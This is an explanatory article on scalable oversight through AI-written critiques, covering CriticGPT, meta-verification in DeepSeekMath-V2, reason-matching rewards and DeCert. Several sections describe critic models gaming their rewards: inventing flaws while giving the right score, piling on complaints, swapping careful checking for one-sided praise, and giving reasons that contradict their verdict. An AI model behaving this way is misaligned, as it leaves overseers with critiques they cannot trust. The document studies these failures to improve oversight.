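# Natural-language critiques of AI answers: do they identify the real error, and how do people judge them?

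## What a critique is, and what it means for one to be correct and relevant

A natural-language critique is a written description, in ordinary words, of what is wrong with an answer. In AI research, the answer usually comes from a large language model, and often the critique does too. A model that writes critiques is called a critic, whether its developers trained it to do so or simply prompted it. Researchers want critics mainly because people have to judge the work of AI models and miss many of the errors.

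Much of the vocabulary comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues. A question is any task given to a model, and an answer is the model's output, such as a summary, a proof or code. A verdict is only a judgement of whether the answer has a flaw or, when there are two answers, which is better. A critique describes the flaw in words. In one of the study's examples, a story features a quiet king called "Minecraft Steve", and the answer describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the answer has a flaw, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The explanation is the part of a critique that identifies the error and gives the reason it is one.

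### Why people want critiques

Much of a chat model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Further training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. No step checks the answers against the truth. If the raters overlook a certain kind of bug, the reward model learns to score code with that bug as good, and the chat model learns to write more of it.

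Raters do overlook flaws. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an experiment with summaries that people had written to contain an important but subtle flaw. Unassisted evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time, although the summaries took about ten minutes to check and the researchers did not think the task was hard.

How an answer sounds also affects whether people notice its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored answers for overall quality while another marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful ones. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors,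 and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The 2023 models were weak by present standards, but the bias is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why more fluent answers would have removed it.

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot assess well alone. One of the simplest is to show a person a critique of an AI's answer before they judge it. A person who judges the answer with this help is an assisted judge. The hope is that confirming an error is easier than finding it. But an assisted judge may believe a bad critique, so it matters what makes a critique bad.

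### One bug and four critiques

A two-line Python function is enough to show most of the ways a critique can go right or wrong. It comes from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT. The question asks for a function that makes a list of n lists, and the answer is:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
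```

This looks right. With n = 3 it even prints right, as three empty lists inside a bigger one. But the asterisk repeats a reference to one list and never makes a second list, so all three entries are the same object. Python's *2.3.6 Sequence Types*, a page from an old edition of the language's official documentation, warns that this "often haunts new Python programmers". The trouble shows as soon as anyone uses the result:

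```python
lists = n_lists(3)
lists[0].append(3)
print(lists)    # [[3], [3], [3]]
```

The 3 was added to the first list but appeared in all of them. Writing `[[] for _ in range(n)]` fixes this by creating a new list on each iteration.

Now take four critiques of the function:

- **A:** "This is wrong. The code repeats a single list n times, so changing one entry changes all of them."
- **B:** "The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive."
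- **C:** "The function crashes when n is 0."
- **D:** "This is wrong. Python cannot multiply a list by a number, so the line raises an error."

Critique A names the real error. Critique B is a nitpick, a true complaint too minor to matter. Critique C makes a false claim, meaning that it reports a problem the answer does not have, which some papers call a hallucinated problem. When n = 0, the function returns an empty list without raising an error. Critique D also rests on a false claim, because Python does allow multiplying a list by a number, which is how the bug arose. But D's first sentence is true, because the answer is wrong.

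False claims in a critique can look carefully reasoned. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a pattern on competition programming problems in which the critic traces correct code step by step, makes a mistake in the trace, and bases an objection on the wrong result. A reader who does not repeat the trace has little basis for judging the objection.

### Correctness, relevance and the verdict

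A critique is correct if its claims are true, and relevant to the extent that they bear on whether the answer does its job. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes finer distinctions than most work. It presents 951 critiques of arguments, many of them philosophical, each rated by hand on scales from 0 to 1. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Centrality is how badly the argument would suffer if the points the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those points. Centrality times strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes, so a product of 0.25 means a quarter of it. Under this rubric, a nitpick can be perfectly correct and still be a very bad critique.

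The same distinctions carry over to the Python function, with one column added for the verdict:

| Critique | Is the complaint true? | Would it matter if true? | Verdict on the answer | Names the real error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one shared list | Yes | Yes, the function fails at its only job | Wrong (correct verdict) | Yes |
| B: vague name | Yes | Hardly | None given | No |
| C: crash at zero | No | Somewhat | None given | No |
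| D: lists cannot be multiplied | No | Yes, nothing would run | Wrong (correct verdict) | No |

A and D have the same verdict, so a test of only whether the critic called the answer wrong gives both full marks. A sloppier test, which counts every complaint as a verdict of "wrong", passes B and C as well. The difference between A and D matters when somebody acts on the critique. A programmer who believed D might replace the asterisk with a loop that adds the same list n times, which would keep the bug.

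Cooper and colleagues' dataset contains a real example of D. The argument being critiqued tries to derive an "ought" from an "is": one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Both critiques say that the argument fails. Three expert raters gave the first critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

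Models often pick the better answer for flawed reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked models to choose between two answers and give reasons, then compared those reasons with a human's. Among correct verdicts, the reasons were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper persuasively attributes this to having only two options, since a guess is then right half the time, whereas a bad derivation in mathematics seldom gives the right number. However, "flawed" here means unlike the human's critique, as judged by another model, and a human can overlook a good reason.

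*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such reasons. The task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the response that the human expert preferred. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response exceeded the character limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini gave none of the four. It praised the emoji and credited the preferred response for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters".

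An explanation can be coherent and still support a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that act as judges, human annotators read the reasons models gave for wrong verdicts. The annotators could infer the model's verdict from 87% of these reasons, while only 2% pointed to the correct verdict.

### Counting claims

Most critiques make several claims, and two ratios describe a critic's overall performance. Precision is the share of the critic's claims that identify real problems. Recall is the share of the real problems in the answer that the critic identifies.

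Suppose one critic had listed A, B, C and D together, making four claims about a function with one real problem. Recall is 1 out of 1, or 100%, and precision is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Precision rises to 50% if the person counting accepts the nitpick as a real problem. Papers differ on whether nitpicks count, which is worth checking before comparing their figures.

The trade-off is easier to see in longer answers. Suppose a program has five bugs. One critic makes three claims, each identifying a different real bug, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. Another makes twelve claims that cover all five bugs, so its precision is 42% and its recall is 100%. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed bug does and how long it takes someone to discard seven useless comments. Cooper and colleagues' scales behave similarly. Adding many bad arguments to one good one usually leaves centrality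 times strength unchanged but lowers correctness.

### When raters agree

The ratios depend on people judging which claimed errors are real, and they mean little if two people judge differently. Studies therefore report rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same judgement, but the raw percentage can make the raters look much more reliable than they are.

Imagine two raters who each read the same 100 critiques and mark the ones that contain a false claim. Each marks ten. Both mark the same two critiques, and both leave the same 82 unmarked, so they agree on 84 out of 100. That sounds decent. But two people who each marked ten critiques at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far the raters got beyond chance as a share of how far they could have got:

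κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater had marked half the critiques, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters and to graded scales.

Kappa has critics too, because it can be low even when raters rarely disagree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that this problem starts when one label covers more than about 60% of cases, and recommends Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two imaginary raters, AC1 is about 0.80. The coefficients also differ in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* describes a pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder whose kappa was 0.565 and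 whose AC1 was 0.757. For rare false claims, kappa seems to reflect agreement more accurately, since the imaginary raters agreed on only two of the 18 critiques that either of them marked. Either coefficient is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how common each label was.

Nor does agreement make raters right. Two people who both trust a confident tone will agree, and both will miss the error.

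### Who rates, against what standard, on whose errors

Any measure of critique quality depends on who rated the critiques. An experienced Python programmer will notice the shared list, but someone who prints the result once and sees three empty lists will mark critique A as a false claim. Untrained raters also let their judgment of one quality affect their judgment of another. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, though the instructions told them to judge facts separately. Experts disagree for other reasons. When four of Cooper and colleagues' raters scored the same 52 critiques, their large disagreements came mostly from reading the texts differently or wanting different amounts of detail in a refutation. They settled all but three of these disagreements in seven or eight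 hours of meetings.

The standard used to judge a critique matters at least as much. Some studies give raters a reference fault, an error known before anyone rates the critique because someone planted it or an expert recorded it. If the shared list is recorded as the reference fault, raters can easily mark critique D as a miss because it doesn't mention a shared list. Without that record, they have to find the bug first, which raters are bad at. But a reference fault covers only what somebody wrote down, so a critic that finds a second, unlisted bug may be marked as making a false claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses no reference. It counts an answer as correct if a given set of critic models, working against a verifier with a fixed budget, cannot produce a valid critique of it. Correctness is then relative to those critics, and a stronger set might overturn the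 result.

Some of the errors used to test critics are planted. In McAleese and colleagues' illustration, the original function was correct, and a contractor added the shared list on purpose. Planted errors are convenient to score because their location and explanation are already known. But people choose them, often to be hard to spot, so a critic that does well on them may do worse on the mistakes that models make unprompted, or on those in a scientist's published paper.

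## How models are trained to write critiques

Almost any chat model will write a critique if asked. To train it to write better ones, developers have to tell good critiques from bad ones many thousands of times, usually without an expert reading each one. Since 2022 they have tried four methods, all of which let some bad critiques through: training the model to imitate critiques that people wrote, asking people to rate the model's own critiques, checking the model's verdicts, and checking its reasons against either a person's reasons or the answers themselves.

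### Imitating critiques that people wrote

The simplest approach is to collect human critiques and train a model to predict them word by word. Saunders and colleagues did this with a task called topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a short story, a news article or a Wikipedia page and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting. Paid labellers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 texts. A single model then learned six related tasks:

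| Task | The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | A question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | A question and an answer | Whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | A question and an answer | A description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | A question, an answer and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Conditional refinement | A question, an answer and a critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
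| Direct refinement | A question and an answer | A better answer |

The researchers had to collect the data in rounds because most of these tasks need a model's output. Labellers first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labellers then judged, criticised and improved that model's summaries. Once a model could write critiques, labellers judged whether its critiques were helpful. The researchers trained one model on all six tasks so that it could use the same knowledge to write critiques as to write summaries.

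This training teaches the model to write what a labeller would probably have written, but the critiques it writes itself are never graded. If it copies the labellers' style but gets the story wrong, nothing in the training corrects it. The helpfulness judgements were about the model's own critiques, but they only taught it to answer yes or no about whether a critique was helpful. After training, the researchers sampled several critiques and used those answers to keep the one with the highest estimated probability of being helpful.

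The critic also could not mark an answer as fine. It learned to write critiques only from flawed answers, and Saunders and colleagues would "force" it to write one even for a perfect summary. They could use the critiqueability score, the model's own estimate that the answer has a flaw, to decide whether to ask for a critique. However, they found signs that their models could detect flaws that they did not put into words, and imitation gives a model no particular reason to start mentioning them.

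For four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order, a short program rather than a person wrote the training critiques, and all of them were correct. One such critique named two adjacent words that were in the wrong order. But this method only works when a program can already check the answer, so a trained critic isn't needed for those tasks.

Human critiques are expensive, so in *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic at Meta on corrections that people had already posted online for free. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 Reddit forums, including AskHistorians and AskCulinary. They used the post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

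Most replies are not critiques, so the team filtered them. They kept replies with phrases such as "beg to differ" or "you're right", and replies after which the answer's author had edited the answer. A reply that called the answer wrong also needed a vote score above 2 and higher than the answer's. The team added 1,317 critiques from professional annotators, at a quoted price of $8 each. The annotators saw a correct answer beside the flawed one, which made the errors easier to find. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the full set of about 8,000 examples.

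Votes measure what readers like, which includes jokes and sometimes confident mistakes. In one training example, the question is whether Internet Explorer would support rounded corners. The critique calls the answer "obviously wrong", gives a reason, and ends with "Someone pls kill IE". A model that imitates this text learns its tone as well as its correction.

A model trained to imitate critiques can write one that sounds knowledgeable but is wrong. One answer given to Shepherd said that frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd called this inaccurate and said in its correction that some frogs "are herbivorous and primarily eat plants, fruits, and vegetables". Adult frogs eat animals almost without exception, so the correction is further from the truth than the answer was. It still reads like a knowledgeable commenter's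 post, and training by imitation rewards only that resemblance. During training, the developers looked at Shepherd's own critiques only to decide which saved version to keep. They read its output on 20 examples, shortlisted three versions, and used GPT-4 to help pick one. People later rated more of Shepherd's suggestions very useful than ChatGPT's, but they also found more of its verdicts wrong.

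### Rating the model's own critiques

The obvious remedy is to let the model write critiques and have people grade them. This is RLHF again, with critiques in place of chat answers. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT this way in 2024, starting from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the ChatGPT of the time:

1. **Plant a bug.** A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, edits a subtle bug into it, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
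2. **Sample critiques.** The critic writes several critiques of the sabotaged code.
3. **Rate them.** The same contractor sees three of the critic's critiques beside a fourth made from their own description of the bug. On scales from 1 to 7, they rate whether each critique names the planted bug, misses any severe problem, contains a nitpick, contains a fake problem and is concise. They also rate how good it is compared with the others.
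4. **Train a reward model.** A second model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. **Train the critic.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes critiques that the reward model scores highly more likely, in small steps.

Roughly 7,300 of the code answers had a planted bug and roughly 5,700 were unaltered, an estimate based on the paper's totals and average lengths.

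ChatGPT wrote plenty of buggy code unaided, but the team used code with planted bugs so that the contractors rating critiques would have one thing they could be sure about. Without a known bug, a contractor may prefer the better-written critique, fail to check an obscure claim, or not notice that every critique has missed the worst problem. Many answers also have no serious bug, so there is little for critiques to get right. Critics trained only on untouched code did far worse in tests that GPT-4 graded. The team suspects that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, and that the reward model learned less from their ratings as a result.

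Once the bug is recorded, a critique like D of the Python function can no longer succeed on tone alone. This is a big improvement on imitation, which has no step where anyone would notice that the critique missed the bug.

Critiques that contain fake problems can still get high ratings. Contractors record fake problems and nitpicks separately, but the reward model is trained only on the overall rating. A fake problem therefore lowers the critic's reward only if the contractor notices it and marks the whole critique down. The team told contractors to prefer accurate and concise critiques, but contractors still have to weigh false claims against real bugs found, and a critique with both may well be rated higher than one with neither. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more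 real ones.

A critic trained on planted bugs also learns which kinds of bugs people plant. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. These omissions usually didn't lower a critique's rating, because a contractor checking for one known bug is unlikely to mark a critique down for missing another error that nobody recorded.

The team extrapolated that a model without critique training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs. But the PPO-trained critic was cautious and made few claims, so the team added a search procedure to get longer critiques without retraining it.

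### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT writes critiques in a fixed format, quoting a piece of the code, which the paper calls a highlight, and then commenting on it. Force Sampling Beam Search makes the model write extra highlights and uses the reward model to choose among the resulting critiques.

The search begins by inserting the characters that open a quotation, so that the model has to pick some piece of code to discuss. The model finishes the critique in four different ways. The reward model scores all four, and the search keeps the best two. It then removes the marker that ends each critique, opens another quotation, and has the model continue each of them in four ways. This makes eight new critiques, and the search again keeps two. There are four rounds in all, so the total is 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The paper's formula gives the same number:

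n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

where n is the number of continuations, k the number of critiques kept, and d the number of rounds. From all 28, the search returns the critique with the highest value of

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

A candidate critique's total score is the reward model's score plus a fixed bonus, called the modifier, for each highlight. A larger modifier favors longer critiques. Suppose one candidate has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a reward score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with a modifier of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting as the standard version.

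A user can therefore choose between a critic that misses fewer errors and one that invents fewer. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. The bonus is also the same for every highlight, whether or not the complaint is true. Only the reward model can penalize a false complaint, and it learned from the same raters, with the same blind spots. Because the search forces each candidate to start with a quotation, the critic also has little room to report that the code is fine. When the team ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, so the search could not replace the training.

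### Rewarding the right verdict

Collecting human ratings is slow. If each answer is already labelled right or wrong, a program can check a critic model's verdicts without new ratings, so the critic can be trained on far more examples. Researchers hope that a model that gives correct verdicts does so by finding the real errors.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried this on mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, describes any problems, and gives a score of its own. Its reward was

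R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the mathematician's score, s′ is the verifier's, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include the verifier's description of the problems. If a proof is flawed, the verifier can get the full reward by giving the right score and describing flaws that don't exist. It can even get a higher reward than a verifier that finds the real flaw. Suppose a mathematician gave 0.5 to a proof with one small gap. A verifier that misses the gap, makes up another one and gives 0.5 gets a reward of 1, while one that finds the real gap but treats it as fatal and gives 0 gets only 0.5.

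The team's remedy was a second critic, which criticises the first. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses for whether the problems in them were real and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier on those judgements, and then multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms multiply, an analysis whose problems are all invented now earns nothing, however accurate its score. In the example, the analysis with the made-up gap earns 0, and the one with the real gap but the wrong score earns 0.25 if the meta-verifier objects only to the score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

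That improvement is probably real, but the meta-verifier measured it, and the verifier had just been trained to score well on the meta-verifier. Measured quality would also have gone up if the verifier had learned to invent problems that the meta-verifier could not detect as false. New ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

Meta-verification also does little about missed errors. The meta-verifier's instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no problems, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification is meant to protect precision, so recall depends on R_score. A verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof full marks gets an R_score of 0. But if a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that describes only one of them and gives the proof 0 can still earn the full reward. The meta-verifier's scale is also coarse. An analysis with some real problems and some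 invented ones gets 0.5, whether it invented one or nine.

Meta-verification is easier than finding errors, so the team could eventually label proofs without mathematicians. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier voted on the ones that reported problems. If the vote upheld enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no valid problem was found, it received 1. These labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

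They used the same idea to train a model to criticise its own work. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment, which had to give the right score and valid reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 24% of the full reward if it correctly explains what is wrong, and nothing if it says the proof is correct.

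### When the verdict is a choice between two answers

The loophole is wider when the critic only has to pick the better of two answers, because guessing is right half the time. Generative reward models, which developers use to train chat models, normally work this way. They compare two answers, write reasons, and choose one.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained a model only on whether its verdicts were correct, and compared its reasons with those of human experts before and after training. Its verdicts improved, but the share of the experts' reasons that it matched fell from 25% to 21%. On a separate set of creative writing tasks, the share fell from 24% to 17%.

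The model mostly replaced the good reasons with praise. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. Vague statements that didn't locate the error, such as "the code has a logical error", also became more common. The paper's explanation is that careful checking takes effort and seldom changes which answer the model picks, so training on verdicts gradually reduces it. This seems right, and it means that besides leaving bad critiques unpenalized, verdict training can make a model that used to check answers stop doing so.

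### Rewarding the right reasons

If an expert has explained what is wrong with an answer, a critic can be trained by rewarding it for giving the same reasons. Three methods from 2026 do this, and each counts matching reasons differently. All three use HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* splits each human explanation into separate reasons. The critic must list its own reasons, most important first, and another model matches the two lists. Each reason can match only one other, so a single broad complaint cannot count as a match for several specific ones. The reward is average precision, a measure that search engines use for ranked results. For each match in the critic's list, precision is the share of reasons up to that point that have matched. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided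 by the number of human reasons. If the human expert gave two reasons and the critic matches them in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the matches are in third and fourth place, the score is 0.42.

The method multiplies the reward for the reasons by 1 if the model's choice is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. When only the reasons were rewarded, the model wrote reasons that favored one answer and then picked the other. With both parts in the reward, the share of expert reasons it matched rose from 25% to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On the creative writing tasks, which different people had annotated, the share rose only from 24% to 25%. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

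*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are. A model extracts the core arguments from the human's critique and the critic's, leaving out nitpicks, and then compares them. The critic gets 0 if its verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, it gets 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues considered using recall alone but warn that it leads to reward hacking, meaning that the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A critic could do this by piling on complaints, since an extra complaint can raise recall but never lower it.

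They also tested whether the human critique was necessary. On a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether each critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's core arguments with the human's.

Most datasets have no human critiques, only a record of which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on examples with human critiques, and used its predictions as the reward on the rest. They had to keep retraining MetaRM as the critic changed, because it otherwise became less accurate. The finished critic used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives on the test set, compared with 1,633 for a critic trained only on verdicts. It used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the verdict-only critic used "comprehensive"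 and "clear" more often.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, wanted to get more than a single number out of each human critique. Their method trains one model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

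so that getting a point wrong costs twice as much as leaving it out. A critique with the right verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of this score. The human critiques covered 12,000 training examples, and the model that writes checklists had to generalise to another 48,000 that had only a preferred answer.

EnGRICH also uses the checklist to give the critic second attempts. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same example, so the critic learns nothing when every attempt has the wrong verdict and scores 0. In that case, EnGRICH shows the critic one of its failed attempts with the marked checklist, but not the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new attempt reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old one. Both uses of the checklist seem to help. Without the Keypoint-F1 reward, the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%,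 and without the second attempts, it rose to 20%. GPT-5.5 judged whether the critiques were reliable by comparing them with human critiques.

All three rewards would favour critique A of the Python function over critique D, provided that a human had written down the shared list. They are less good at punishing false claims that come on top of the right reasons. Suppose an expert gave two reasons, both of them on EnGRICH's checklist, and four critics all have the right verdict:

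| Critique | Average precision | Core-argument F1 | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 (bonus) | 1.00 |
| Both reasons, then three invented faults | 1.00 | 0.57 (bonus) | 1.00 |
| Three invented faults, then both reasons | 0.33 | 0.57 (bonus) | 1.00 |
| One of the two reasons | 0.50 | 0.67 (bonus) | 0.67 |

Average precision ignores everything after the last match, so a critic can add invented faults at the end without lowering its score. Keypoint-F1 counts only points on the checklist, so an invented fault unrelated to them does not affect it. Invented faults do lower core-argument F1, but the bonus is all or nothing, and three of them are not enough to lose it. Two of the three rewards score the critique with three invented faults higher than the short one that makes a single true point. Critics may or may not learn to exploit this, but the reward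 does not discourage it.

Scoring can also make the opposite mistake when a critic finds a real error that the expert overlooked. Average precision and core-argument F1 count it as a made-up error, and Keypoint-F1 gives no credit for it unless the checklist happens to include it. Training on these metrics can therefore discourage, or fail to reward, finding the errors that people miss, which the critic is supposed to do.

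### Checking reasons without an expert's explanation

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to avoid both problems by checking the critique against the answers themselves. Their method, DeCert, has no human explanations to work from. It breaks a critique into separate claims, notes which claims rest on which others, and has models score three things:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether each conclusion follows from the claims it rests on.
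- **Coverage:** whether the critique deals with the differences that matter. A model lists up to six of them from the question and the two answers, without seeing the critique.
- **Decision support:** whether the claims that survive these checks are enough to justify the verdict, even on the least favourable reading of whatever the critique left open.

When soundness is calculated, the weakest claim under each heading, such as correctness or clarity, sets that heading's score, and a conclusion can be no more valid than the weakest claim beneath it. On a coding question, correctness has a weight of 0.4. If one claim about an invented bug has a validity of 0.1 and every other claim is fully valid, soundness falls to 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. Adding true claims does not raise it. The invented faults at the end of the second critique in the table would therefore lower its soundness sharply.

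The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so one bad score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

DeCert then turns the scores into pairs of better and worse critiques. For each example, Sun and colleagues sampled eight critiques from two models. If some verdicts were right and some wrong, they paired the best critique with the worst, always ranking a right verdict above a wrong one. If all eight verdicts were right, they paired the critique with the best reasons with the one with the worst, as long as the gap was large enough. Training that scores only the verdict gains nothing from these cases, which supplied about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train the critic to prefer the better critique in each pair.

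After training, the critic agreed more closely with human experts' reasons, although it had never seen any. Its average precision against them rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but only to 0.22 without the pairs in which every verdict was right. Conclusions that did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% of its reasons to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that one answer was more correct fell only from 35% to 25%.

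A better test was to edit one of the answers so that an important problem changed, then check whether the critique changed too. A critic based on Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% after. This is good evidence that its assessments had come to depend more on the content of the answers, since a critic that repeats stock complaints would not improve on this test.

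The weak point is the checking models. If the model that lists the important differences misses the shared list in the Python function, a critique isn't penalized for leaving it out. If the model that checks evidence also makes the error that Python cannot multiply lists, it accepts critique D as sound. GPT-5 mini's 49% on whole critiques is a reason for caution, though checking one small claim at a time should be easier. So far, DeCert's checks have been good enough to improve two models with 8 billion parameters, using judgements from models that are not much stronger. Training a critic that is better than its checkers would be harder, because they would reject some of its true objections as invented.

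## Theory: is judging a critique easier than judging the answer?

Training a critic and using one both assume that people, or the models used in their place, can judge a critique more easily than the answer. If they can't, a critique only gives them a second text to check. The argument for this assumption is good but holds only under certain conditions, and few experiments have tested the assumption directly.

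### The verification argument

Hard2Verify, a benchmark of AI-written mathematical proofs, includes a problem about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One proof claims early on that every cut must run all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. Expert annotators marked every step of this proof correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the proofs and gives a counterexample to this claim, a square whose top half is one piece and whose bottom half is two pieces side by side. The cut between the lower pieces stops halfway up, but no three pieces share a corner.

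Anyone can check this by hand, without following the rest of the proof or knowing how to solve the problem. Finding it was harder because someone had to doubt the right sentence, which the annotators had read and accepted.

Saunders and colleagues connect this difference to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly, even if finding one might take far longer. One of their artificial tasks is to set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that every clause is true. Finding the right settings can take an enormous search, but checking them takes one pass through the clauses. Checking a critique is even quicker, because it means checking only the one clause said to be false.

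In the analogy, people can do only quick computations and models can do any amount. A model that imitates people can then learn only problems in P, because people have to solve each one to demonstrate it. RLHF reaches NP, because people only check the model's solutions. Critiques go a level higher, to problems of this form:

*Is there an answer such that no critique of it is valid?*

A person can't settle this alone because there are too many possible critiques to check. But if a model searches for the most damaging one, the person has to judge only that critique. Having models criticise the critiques adds another level, and so on.

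The analogy assumes that the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists and that people never misjudge one, but neither assumption holds in practice.

### Noticing, stating and checking

A critique helps only if the critic notices the error and puts it into words, and the reader can check those words. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed for only about half of the errors.

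Noticing an error seems hardest when the critic is the model that wrote the answer. Saunders and colleagues still expected such a critic to find some mistakes, because recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. Their larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Noticing an error can also take a lot of computation. McAleese and colleagues' critics failed to help people judge competition code, and the researchers suspect the critics had too little computation to find the errors.

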